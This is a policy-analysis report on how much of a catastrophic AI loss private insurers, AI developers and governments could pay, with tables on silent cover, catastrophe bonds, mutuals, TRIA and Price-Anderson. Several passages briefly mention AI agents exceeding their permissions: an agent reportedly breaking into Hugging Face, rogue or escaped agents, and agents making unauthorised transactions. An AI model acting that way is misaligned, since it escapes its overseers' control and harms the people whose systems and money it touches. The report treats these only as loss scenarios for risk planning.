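The calculation applies the second percentage only to the unpaid part because insurers as a group should not pay for the same damage twice. A victim's insurer can try to recover what it paid from the liable company, but that moves the cost from one insurer to another.

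The totals are most useful for a cyber disaster. Insurers would probably owe more after a disaster that killed or injured people at work, because workers' compensation pays regardless of fault. If the victims were mostly at home, the amount owed would depend much more on whether a court found someone liable.

### Silent cover

Silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes a risk, made up most of the insured loss from NotPetya. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the same problem with AI. According to Insurance Insider, a claim over an AI mistake might fall under existing professional liability cover if the AI helped to give advice, employment practices cover if it helped to choose staff, directors' and officers' cover if the claim concerned how the company was run, or general liability cover if a customer was harmed.

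Trout and colleagues, citing another source, say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* attributes a similar figure to Aon, which employs three of Trout's co-authors, including Kalinich, so the two figures may not be independent.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that critics accuse AIUC of overstating the danger as part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani answered that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies, and that businesses need to know someone has quantified and managed the risk. His answer is an argument for buying AI insurance, but it doesn't support the 90% figure.

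The 90% figure is still plausible. Specialist AI policies are few and mostly new, while millions of businesses have older policies, so most of whatever AI risk insurers carry is probably in the older ones. But the total is unknown. If insurers' exposure to AI agents is small, the silent part is small too, so the critics could be right that the danger is overstated even if the percentage is accurate. Leung and colleagues' much lower figure of 27.5% doesn't contradict the 90%, because they counted kinds of cover regardless of how many customers each had.

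The share of AI losses that insurers would owe may already be falling. Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either explicitly covering it or excluding it entirely. General liability insurers were further behind. Lockton Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Lockton, concluded in February 2026 that they did not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

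Insurers that do not ask clients about AI cannot add up what they might owe. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on how clients used AI and based their answers mostly on opinion. Nearly half thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters might have chosen clients who manage AI risk better than average, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

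Silent cover makes the insured loss uncertain. Suppose insured companies owe $54 billion, as in the high case before exclusions, and 90% of it falls under silent policies. Insurers would owe about $5 billion before limits if courts sided with them in every dispute, and the full $54 billion if courts always sided with policyholders.

Courts have ruled both for and against policyholders in coverage disputes. US courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, and Merck won its appeal over NotPetya even though its policies excluded acts of war. But most US courts accepted insurers' argument that pandemic closures were not physical damage. With AI agents, the dispute could depend on how a cyber policy defines "user". CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check this definition, because if it means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what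 a rogue agent does.

### Who bears the rest

In the middle case, insurers pay $21 billion of the $100 billion loss, which the industry can survive. That is about half of what the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires cost them. The victims and the companies at fault bear the other $79 billion. Companies are legally liable for $40 billion and their liability insurers pay $7 billion, so up to $33 billion depends on whether those companies have the money. A large developer might pay some of it over several years, but a small firm that used the model would probably go bankrupt, leaving its customers with little.

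Exclusions would reduce the insurers' share of an AI loss, which would make that share more predictable. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the excluded coverage, and he calls this "repurchase demand". At limits of $50 million or less, the repurchased coverage would help a hospital that made one wrong diagnosis much more than it would help the victims of a disaster.

Exclusions also can't remove the silent cover insurers have already sold. An exclusion takes effect only when a policy renews, and a general liability policy usually covers injuries that happened during its term even if the victim sues years later. An insurer that excluded AI in January 2027 could still owe claims for harm a faulty model caused in 2026, including harm nobody had noticed when the policy ended.

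## The loss at which private insurance runs out

An AI disaster would probably have to cause between $0.5 trillion and $2 trillion of damage, theft, repair costs and interrupted trade before it bankrupted large numbers of US insurers. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of such a loss insurers would owe, or how widely the claims would spread among them. Insurers would stop selling cover for AI after a much smaller loss, and many have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses.

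### Five sizes of loss

For a $100 billion loss, insurers would owe between 7.5% and 53% of it, with a middle estimate of 21%. The table applies the low and high shares to losses from $1 billion to $10 trillion and compares the results with the $1.3 trillion of capital that US property-casualty insurers hold. The last column relies on estimates that catastrophe reinsurance prices rise significantly after an insured loss of about $115 billion and that large numbers of insurers fail after one of $350 billion to $400 billion.

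| Economic loss | Insurers owe | Share of US insurers' capital | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.08–0.5 billion | Under 0.1% | Insurers pay, but a single liable company could owe far more than its policy limits |
| $10 billion | $0.8–5 billion | 0.1–0.4% | Insurers pay, and more of them exclude AI |
| $100 billion | $8–53 billion | 0.6–4% | Insurers pay, but many stop covering AI |
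| $1 trillion | $75–530 billion | 6–41% | Reinsurance prices rise in the middle case, and many insurers fail in the high case |
| $10 trillion | $750 billion–5.3 trillion | 58–400% | Many insurers fail even in the low case, and the high case exceeds the capital of all the world's insurers |

A $1 billion loss would barely affect the insurance industry, but it could ruin the company that caused it. A $50 million AI policy would cover 5% of the developer's liability, and even the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025 would pay for less than a third. Private insurance for a single company therefore runs out at a few hundred million dollars at most.

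It is hard to say how small a loss would make insurers withdraw. Reinsurers excluded terrorism only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but insurers have started to exclude AI before any AI catastrophe. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by the law firm Hunton in Bloomberg Law, cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. A loss in the tens of billions would probably lead many insurers to use the exclusions they have filed.

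The same figures can be turned round to give the economic loss at which each effect would occur.

| Effect on US insurers | Insured loss | Economic loss if insurers owe 53% | If they owe 21% | If they owe 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurance prices rise significantly | $115 billion | $0.2 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Many insurers fail | $350–400 billion | $0.7–0.8 trillion | $1.7–1.9 trillion | $4.7–5.3 trillion |
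| The loss equals all their capital | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $6.2 trillion | $17 trillion |

The middle estimate for widespread failures, $1.7 trillion to $1.9 trillion, assumes that claims spread across companies as they have in past disasters. AI claims would probably fall mostly on commercial insurers. About $430 billion of today's capital backs their policies if Hartwig's estimate of a third still holds. If they started to fail in large numbers after losing 27% of that capital, the same proportion as for the whole industry, the insured loss would be about $115 billion and the economic loss about $0.5 trillion. This crude calculation gives a reasonable lower end to the range.

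The low and high shares are least reliable for the smallest and largest losses. One company might be responsible for all of a $1 billion loss, and its policy limits would then reduce what insurers owed. At the other extreme, insurers cannot owe more than the sum of the limits they have sold. Nobody has published that sum for policies that might cover AI, but it is probably less than $5.3 trillion.

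Most published estimates in the trillions include losses that insurers don't cover, so a disaster can cost far more than private insurers could pay and still bankrupt none of them. Trout and colleagues warn of losses of several trillion dollars, but on the middle estimate insurers would owe about $21 billion of that, less than 2% of their capital. Covid-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, yet US insurers' capital grew by about 7% in 2020.

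### The case that AI losses exceed private capacity

The argument that private insurers could not pay for an AI disaster depends on four claims:

1. An AI disaster could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more.
2. Insurers would owe a large part of that.
3. Insurers can use only part of their capital for any one kind of disaster.
4. They could not raise more capital in time.

Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. No AI incident has come close, and the most expensive cyberattack on record cost about $10 billion. Hunton's lawyers argue that most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic, such as an agent carrying out unauthorised transactions, an attack spreading through a shared supplier or a robot injuring workers. The lawyers have a reason to concentrate on such events, because they advise policyholders,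 whose insurance is more likely to pay for them. However, biosecurity specialists put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% to 1.5%. That is likely enough to plan for by the standard of insurers, who hold capital against events with a 0.5% chance in a year.

The claim that insurers would owe a large part of the loss is much weaker. It is false for lost output and for the value economists put on deaths, and the middle estimate of the insured share of other losses is 21%. Each new exclusion lowers that share. Hunton's lawyers warn that older exclusions for professional services, data loss or bodily injury can also defeat AI claims. They add that some new AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which rules out most large language models. But court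 rulings that favor policyholders on silent cover could push the insured share towards the high estimate.

Insurers can use only part of their capital for one disaster because each company pays only its own claims and much of the capital also backs other risks. In the National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025), the investment manager Integral ILS compares the $750 billion of reinsurance capital with a worst-case hurricane, whose cost it gives as $750 billion with a question mark. If reinsurers needed all their capital for that hurricane, they might seem to have none left for AI losses.

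In principle, reinsurers could use most of their capital to back AI cover as well as their existing cover, because unrelated disasters seldom happen in the same year. Suppose a reinsurer holds $50 billion for a hurricane that occurs once in 100 years. It then sells cover for an AI disaster that would cost it $30 billion, also once in 100 years. Both would happen in the same year only once in 10,000 years. The $50 billion is enough to pay for either one, so the reinsurer needs no more capital to pass the one-in-200 test.

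In practice they do not, because they can't confirm that the AI disaster is a once-in-a-century event or that it would cost only $30 billion. It might also coincide with a fall in the price of shares that reinsurers own. Insurers have been similarly cautious about cyber risk. The cyber market's one-in-200-year loss is only 3% to 7% of the equivalent loss from natural catastrophes, although insurers have enough capital to take on much more cyber risk.

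The historical evidence on whether insurers could raise more capital in time is mixed. Within ten months of the September 2001 attacks, insurers had raised new capital equal to most of what they had lost. Integral ILS estimates that institutions such as pension funds hold $80 trillion, of which only $100 billion is in reinsurance funds. Moving another 1% of the $80 trillion into those funds would add $800 billion, as much as Aon's total for global reinsurance capital. Integral ILS manages such funds, so it has a reason to stress how much they could grow.

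However, new investors want to sell new policies at higher prices and have no reason to pay old claims. An insurer that owes more than it has must persuade investors to rescue it, which is much harder than persuading them to start a new company. Liability claims take years to settle, though, so an insurer can use its profits from those years to pay them. The original claim is therefore mostly right about the money for the disaster itself, but mostly wrong about later disasters unless investors are too frightened of AI to return.

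All four claims are most likely to hold for an attack on workplaces, because insurers cannot cap workers' compensation. In the American Academy of Actuaries' scenario of a large attack on New York, property-casualty insurers would lose about $1.1 trillion in today's money, nearly 90% of their present capital. If AI helped terrorists carry out such an attack, many insurers would go bankrupt unless the government paid part of the claims. The argument is much less convincing for a cyberattack or a faulty model, because insurers can limit or exclude much of the loss.

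### What developers, insurers and brokers say

In its October 2026 registration statement for an initial public offering, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to provide insurance that matches the losses from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review). It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

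Anthropic's warning does not estimate the size of a loss, and it uses the word "potentially". US companies list every serious risk they can think of when they sell shares, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out. Risk factors take up 94 of the filing's 335 pages (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). The warning agrees with the table above only for losses of around a trillion dollars or more, though its remark about expertise applies to much smaller losses.

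AIUC is more optimistic about ordinary AI losses. Its report, by Trout and colleagues, forecasts cover in the billions by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. It puts the limit of private insurance in the low tens of billions, so extreme losses would need other arrangements. That limit looks too low as an estimate of what insurers could pay, because Hurricane Katrina cost them several times as much and they remained in business. It is more reasonable as an estimate of how much cover they would knowingly sell for a risk they can't model, and it is close to the one-in-200 loss in the cyber market. AIUC has an interest in both parts of the forecast, since it sells AI insurance and wants to help set up the other arrangements.

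Brokers and specialist insurers mostly describe a current shortage of cover. Nick Studer, head of Marsh's insurance broking arm, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article reprinted in Hindustan Times, that there was "too little capacity in every aspect of the risk" the AI boom creates, but that this was changing. Lewin-Smith, of Testudo, said the cover that the biggest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist AI insurers estimate that those developers are accumulating legal liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

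People with money at stake agree that AI cover is scarce, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because hardly any of them would gain from saying that capacity is ample. Marsh earns commission by finding capacity, and Testudo sells it. Insurers that exclude AI benefit if regulators believe that nobody could insure it. Some people in the industry want the US government to take on part of developers' liability, and a shortage of private cover is their best argument. The low limits on actual policies are better evidence, and they clearly show a shortage.

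### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Leung and colleagues suggest judging any new arrangement by asking which condition of insurability it relaxes. Their six conditions include independent losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a price that both sides accept. Catastrophe bonds mainly help with the size of the loss, because investors can lose only what they put in.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the bonds could cover extreme risks that ordinary insurers refuse and push AI developers to adopt tougher safety standards. Investors would demand more interest on the bonds of a developer they thought more likely to cause a disaster, so that developer could save money by becoming safer.

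The usual objection to catastrophe bonds is their cost, since investors must deposit the full amount of cover at the start. A reinsurer can promise far more than it holds if its risks are unrelated. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies with independent risks, an insurer charged $10,720 for each $1 million of cover. If investors deposited the full $1 million for each policy and wanted the same 8% a year, the price would be $90,000.

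Catastrophe bonds lose almost all of their price disadvantage when all the claims have one cause, because the insurer then needs nearly the full amount too and charges $89,200. The bonds are therefore poor value for ordinary AI losses but competitive for covering the failure of a model that every policyholder uses. Neither price is attractive, and the bonds don't lower the cost of the risk itself.

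Investors accept lower returns on hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster might make AI companies' shares fall sharply, and most pension funds own many of those shares. A fund that also held AI catastrophe bonds would then lose on both at once, so it would want a higher return.

The bonds also need a trigger, a condition that determines when investors lose their money. Hurricane bonds use several kinds, and each is harder to apply to AI:

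- **The issuer's own losses.** Investors would have to trust the company's accounts, and lawsuits over a faulty model could take years to settle.
- **The whole industry's losses.** Verisk's PCS unit already counts these for large cyber events, but for AI someone would also have to decide whether AI caused the event.
- **A physical measurement, such as wind speed.** The number of hours that a provider's model was unavailable would work well for an outage, but it would miss a model that kept running and gave wrong answers.

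A poorly designed trigger can make a bond nearly useless. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, paid out only after an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks and met several other conditions. They released about $196 million for poor countries in spring 2020, after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

Another problem, according to Trout and colleagues, is that developers know far more about their models than investors do. Investors would need someone to assess the risk for them before trading in the bonds could reveal how dangerous they think AI is, as some economists hope it would. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace standards, audits and underwriting. This helps explain why bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, even though cyber insurance has had a functioning market for two decades.

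The AI bonds that insurers are now planning would protect the AI industry's buildings and pay nothing to people harmed by its models. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that insurers are considering bonds of up to $1 billion for a single data centre or group of data centres, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. They also plan separate investment vehicles for cyberattacks and interrupted business. Lenders want the cover because new projects cost tens of billions of dollars. The bonds could even reduce the money available for people harmed by AI models, since cover for those harms would draw on the same investors.

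The catastrophe bond market was worth $54 billion in mid-2025. An AI bond market of that size would cover the high estimate of insured losses from a $100 billion disaster, but it would have to grow from almost nothing.

### An insurer owned by the AI developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, who pay each other's claims through it. Trout and colleagues want the leading AI developers to form one for catastrophes. The mutual and the bonds would relax different conditions of insurability. Developers understand their competitors' models better than outside insurers do, and each could lose money if another was careless.

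The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which US nuclear power companies own and which was a response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, which hurt every operator although only one had an accident. The operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect each other's plants, and NEIL followed in 1980. NEIL pays for damage to its members' plants, up to about $2.75 billion per site, and for replacement electricity while a plant is shut. If it runs short, it can charge members extra premiums of up to ten times their annual premium.

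Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the nuclear power companies' mutual insurer, is a good precedent for competitors supervising each other but a weaker one for paying claims. It covers property with a known value, while a different law governs nuclear companies' liability to the public. An AI mutual would cover harm to the public, which has no obvious maximum. Shipowners' mutuals are a closer precedent because they insure liability, but they cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and spread the risk over thousands of ships. An AI mutual might have five members, and one very large loss could exhaust the funds of all of them.

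In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published in *Lawfare*, Dattani (2026) and two AIUC colleagues emphasize safety. Their proposed mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits can't do this because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. AIUC would be an obvious candidate for some of the mutual's work.

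Developers are unlikely to form a mutual voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an earlier paper by the AIUC report's lead author, proposes that the law require developers to insure their catastrophic risks, and only those, through a specialist insurer or mutual. The law would also bar them from using a captive owned by one company. A company that insures through its own captive has no outside insurer checking its safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly considered captives, which supports Trout's view that they would not choose a mutual voluntarily.

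Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal that would create the same incentive by making all the leading developers pay whatever a bankrupt competitor still owed its victims. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might set up a mutual insurer to protect themselves, as many of the largest US law firms have done. The proposal would also give victims more money than one company had. However, a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a careless one.

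Supporters of pooling disagree about what the pool should cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes an industry pool for frequent, non-catastrophic losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout would do nearly the opposite and leave routine losses to ordinary insurers. The choice depends largely on how much developers could pay. If the pool could raise only a few billion dollars, Stetler's version would be more realistic.

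No estimate of members' contributions has been published, but a rough one can be made from Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic held about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). This estimate assumes that the mutual has five members, that Google pledges as much as Anthropic, and that the other three each pledge half as much.

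| Share of its cash and investments that Anthropic pledges | Anthropic's pledge | Total for five members |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 billion | $23 billion |
| 10% | $13 billion | $46 billion |
| 25% | $33 billion | $116 billion |

In the middle case for a $100 billion disaster, liable companies owe $40 billion and their insurers pay $7 billion, which leaves $33 billion. A mutual whose members had pledged 10% could pay the full $33 billion if the liable companies were members. A $1 trillion disaster leaves $330 billion, and even a mutual with 25% pledges could pay only about a third of that.

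However, the mutual would owe nothing if its members were not the companies held liable. Courts may find it easier to blame the business that used a model than the developer that made it. Trout and colleagues suggest a law that makes one party responsible for certain catastrophic harms and protects the others in the supply chain from liability. If that party were the developer, the mutual's money would reach far more victims.

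Money that members deposit in advance would be available after a disaster, but they would lose the use of tens of billions of dollars. NEIL can rely partly on later payments because people still need electricity after an accident. AI developers, however, might lose customers and investors just when the mutual asked them for money.

### The developers' own balance sheets

After a disaster, a developer would have to pay much of what it owed from its own funds. Anthropic had $132 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is about a tenth of the capital of all US property-casualty insurers and more than 2,600 times the largest specialist AI policy.

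The share sale would add $56 billion to $63 billion to that, before fees. Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Hunton's lawyers cite reports that investors had ordered six times as many shares as were available. The sale would raise more than investors had put into the entire catastrophe bond market by mid-2025, which suggests that they strongly prefer buying shares in an AI company to insuring one.

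Anthropic also has other uses for this money. Muppidi and Hirsch count up to $807 billion of contracts for computing power and infrastructure, more than six times Anthropic's cash and investments. Anthropic can cancel some of them, including a SpaceX lease that it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027, but it must pay for others whether or not it uses the computers. It may be able to afford them, since its quarterly revenue grew from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. But a disaster that drove away customers would reduce that revenue, and Anthropic would still owe many of the payments.

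In a US bankruptcy, people whom a company has injured usually rank equally with its other unsecured creditors, including suppliers. Suppose a developer has $132 billion left, courts award victims $100 billion, and suppliers claim $200 billion for contracts it can no longer honour. Each creditor would receive 44 cents on the dollar, so the victims would get $44 billion, even though the developer had enough cash to pay them in full.

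## The loss at which governments run out

The US government could probably raise about $6 trillion after a disaster, because it borrowed and spent a similar share of national output during the Covid-19 pandemic. A small rich state might struggle after a loss of tens of billions of dollars, and a poor state that borrows in foreign currency might struggle after a loss of a few billion. The US government has legally committed to pay far less than it could, and neither of its two best-known commitments would apply to an ordinary accident caused by AI.

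### The terrorism insurance programme

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Under the law, the government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay commercial policyholders after an attack. Insurers pay no premium for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), but they must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. The programme excludes life, health and home insurance.

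The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the steps between an attack and a federal payment:

1. **Certification.** The Treasury Secretary must certify that one or more individuals committed a violent or dangerous act to coerce the American public or influence the government. The act must cause damage in the United States and at least $5 million of property-casualty losses.
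2. **Trigger.** Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in the year.
3. **Deductible.** Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered kinds of insurance. Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, told Congress that these deductibles range from under $1 million to over $1 billion.
4. **Federal share.** The government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible.
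5. **Cap.** Federal help stops when insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, counting what insurers and the government pay together. An insurer that has paid its deductible owes nothing above the cap.
6. **Recoupment.** The Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover. If insurers paid less than a set amount ($58.7 billion in 2026), it must collect 140% of the shortfall. If the total insured loss was smaller than $58.7 billion, the Treasury measures the shortfall from that loss instead.

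The Treasury has never certified an attack as an act of terrorism, so insurers have received no federal payments. Insurers, including captives, earned about $77 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it by seven years (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). After that vote, the two chambers still had to agree on one text. The House bill would raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029 and otherwise leave the programme much as it is.

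### An AI loss under the terrorism programme

Most AI disasters would not be certified as acts of terrorism. Faulty model updates are accidents, and ransomware gangs usually want money. No individual was trying to coerce the public when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. An attack in which terrorists released an engineered pathogen with a model's help could qualify.

The federal government might pay little even after a certified attack, because it reimburses insurers only for what they owe under their policies. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, which many policies exclude. AI exclusions could have the same effect. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, so an insurer that excludes AI from a whole policy could probably also refuse a claim for an AI-assisted attack. The programme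 also excludes professional liability, one of the types of insurance where AI claims are most likely.

Suppose the Treasury certified an AI-assisted attack and insurers owed 21% of the economic loss, the middle estimate from earlier, all under covered policies. Premiums for the covered kinds of insurance came to $327.0 billion in 2025, so insurers' deductibles total $65.4 billion. How much the government pays depends heavily on which insurers receive the claims. The table compares claims spread in proportion to premiums with claims that fall entirely on insurers with 10% of premiums.

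| Economic loss | How claims fall | Insurers pay | Government pays | Above the cap | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Spread evenly | $21.0 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $79 billion |
| $100 billion | On a tenth of the market | $9.4 billion | $11.6 billion | Nothing | $79 billion |
| $1 trillion | Spread evenly | $72.3 billion | $27.7 billion | $110 billion | $790 billion |
| $1 trillion | On a tenth of the market | $25.2 billion | $74.8 billion | $110 billion | $790 billion |

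In the second row, the Treasury would have to collect $16.2 billion from commercial policyholders, $4.6 billion more than it paid out. The programme would in effect lend money to insurers, and their customers would repay it with a markup. Taxpayers would bear a net cost only in the largest losses. In the last row, the compulsory surcharge recovers $46.9 billion of the $74.8 billion. In the third row, no surcharge is compulsory, though the Treasury could still choose to impose one.

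The cap does more than the federal money to protect insurers from a trillion-dollar loss. In the third row, insurers would owe $210 billion without the programme and pay $72.3 billion with it. The government covers $27.7 billion of the difference, and policyholders lose the other $110 billion because the law cuts their claims. One modelling company put the largest loss from a nuclear, biological or chemical attack at $625 billion, according to the Federal Insurance Office. At that size, policyholders would receive roughly 16 cents on the dollar under the cap.

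The Treasury's 2026 exercise, in which terrorists attack data centres in Virginia and disable a cloud provider, shows how much federal payments depend on the distribution of claims among insurers. Insurers estimated that they would owe $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion for cyber losses. The government would pay $4.8 billion of that total, even though the total was less than a quarter of all insurers' combined deductibles. Almost half of the federal money would go to captives, which have small deductibles because they collect little premium.

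This would matter to AI developers that set up captives. A captive that collected $50 million in eligible premiums would have a deductible of $10 million. If it owed $1 billion after a certified attack on its owner's data centres, the government would pay $792 million.

The exercise left out liability claims because insurers find it too hard to predict how people would sue over a third party's attack. Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version of the data call, which would need to cover liability to be useful.

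### The nuclear liability law

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents as well as attacks, but only at nuclear facilities. It requires the operators of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as the market will sell, which since 2024 has been $500 million per site. If the public's losses exceed that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, each owing up to $158 million per reactor plus 5% for legal costs. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to $15.8 billion. Older accounts give about $13 billion because they predate the regulator's 2023 inflation adjustment.

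The operators owe nothing beyond that. Under the law, Congress will review the accident and do what is necessary to compensate the public fully, but the law sets aside no money, and a later Congress could decide to pay little. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident, so the operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

The government had a more direct role at first. In 1957 insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, and Congress added a federal guarantee of $500 million. A 1975 law gradually replaced the guarantee with payments from the operators. Congress has since extended the Act through 2065.

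If Congress copied this design for AI, the pool would cover only harm for which someone is liable, which is 40% of the economic loss in the middle case.

| Who pays | AI loss of $100 billion | AI loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The industry's pool, if as large as the reactor operators' | $15.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Congress, if it chooses | $23.7 billion | $383.7 billion |
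| Harm for which nobody is liable | $60 billion | $600 billion |

Five AI developers would each have to contribute about $3.2 billion to raise as much as the reactor operators, and Anthropic's share would be about 2% of its cash and short-term investments. The limit could therefore be much higher for AI than for nuclear power. The money would also need to arrive faster than it does for nuclear power, where operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year and victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

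A law modelled on Price-Anderson would cover losses from a faulty model, an escaped agent or a criminal attack without anyone having to prove a political motive. The terrorism programme would cover none of these. But Price-Anderson leaves any loss above about $16 billion to the discretion of Congress, so compensation for a very large accident would depend on how much the government could afford.

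### What governments spent in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic is the best recent evidence of what governments can pay when they have promised almost nothing beforehand. GAO counted about $4.6 trillion of US federal relief and recovery funding in six laws passed in 2020 and 2021, or just over a fifth of a year's GDP. Part of it substituted for the business interruption insurance that most firms lacked. The Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans. The lending roughly equaled the surplus of all US home, car and business insurers, by their trade group's figure.

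The government borrowed nearly all of the money. Federal deficits were $3.1 trillion in 2020 and $2.8 trillion in 2021, and federal debt held by the public rose from 79% of annual output to nearly 100%. The Federal Reserve increased its holdings of government bonds by about $3 trillion between March 2020 and early 2022, roughly half of the two deficits combined. Investors also wanted safe assets, so the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell below 1% during the crisis.

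After the relief spending, US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Consumer prices rose by about 14% in the two years to December 2022, which cut the real value of a fixed payment by about an eighth. Savers and holders of government bonds paid for some of the relief through this loss of value. How much of the inflation came from the spending is disputed, since war and supply shortages also raised prices. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that US fiscal support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. The government's yearly interest payments rose from about $345 billion in 2020 to about $970 billion in 2025.

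Other rich countries did much the same. The British government borrowed about 15% of a year's output in 2020–21, the most since the Second World War, while the Bank of England bought huge amounts of government bonds. European Union countries agreed to borrow jointly on an unprecedented scale for a recovery fund of about €800 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated that extra spending and lost revenue came to about 12% of output in advanced economies by autumn 2021, 6% in emerging economies and 3% in low-income developing countries. Poor countries did less because they could not borrow as much, not because they needed less help.

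### Loss sizes compared with national budgets

The same loss can be a small budget item for one state and larger than the economy of another. The table uses the United States as the large state, New Zealand as the small one and Kenya as the state that borrows in foreign currency. US output is about $30 trillion a year and federal revenue about $5.2 trillion. Annual output and government revenue are roughly $260 billion and $100 billion in New Zealand, and $130 billion and $22 billion in Kenya.

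| Loss | United States | New Zealand | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% of GDP, 0.2% of revenue | 4% of GDP, 10% of revenue | 8% of GDP, 45% of revenue |
| $100 billion | 0.3% of GDP, 2% of revenue | 38% of GDP, 100% of revenue | 77% of GDP, 450% of revenue |
| $1 trillion | 3% of GDP, 19% of revenue | 380% of GDP, 1,000% of revenue | 770% of GDP, 4,500% of revenue |

A trillion-dollar loss confined to New Zealand or Kenya is hard to imagine, because it would destroy most of what either country owns. A loss of $10 billion to $100 billion is conceivable, for example if a faulty model corrupted a country's banking records.

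If governments could again spend the same shares of output as in the pandemic, the United States would have about $6.4 trillion available. New Zealand would have about $30 billion at the average share for advanced economies, and Kenya about $4 billion at the average for low-income developing countries. These figures are based on what governments have spent before, so they are better read as a lower estimate of the most they could spend.

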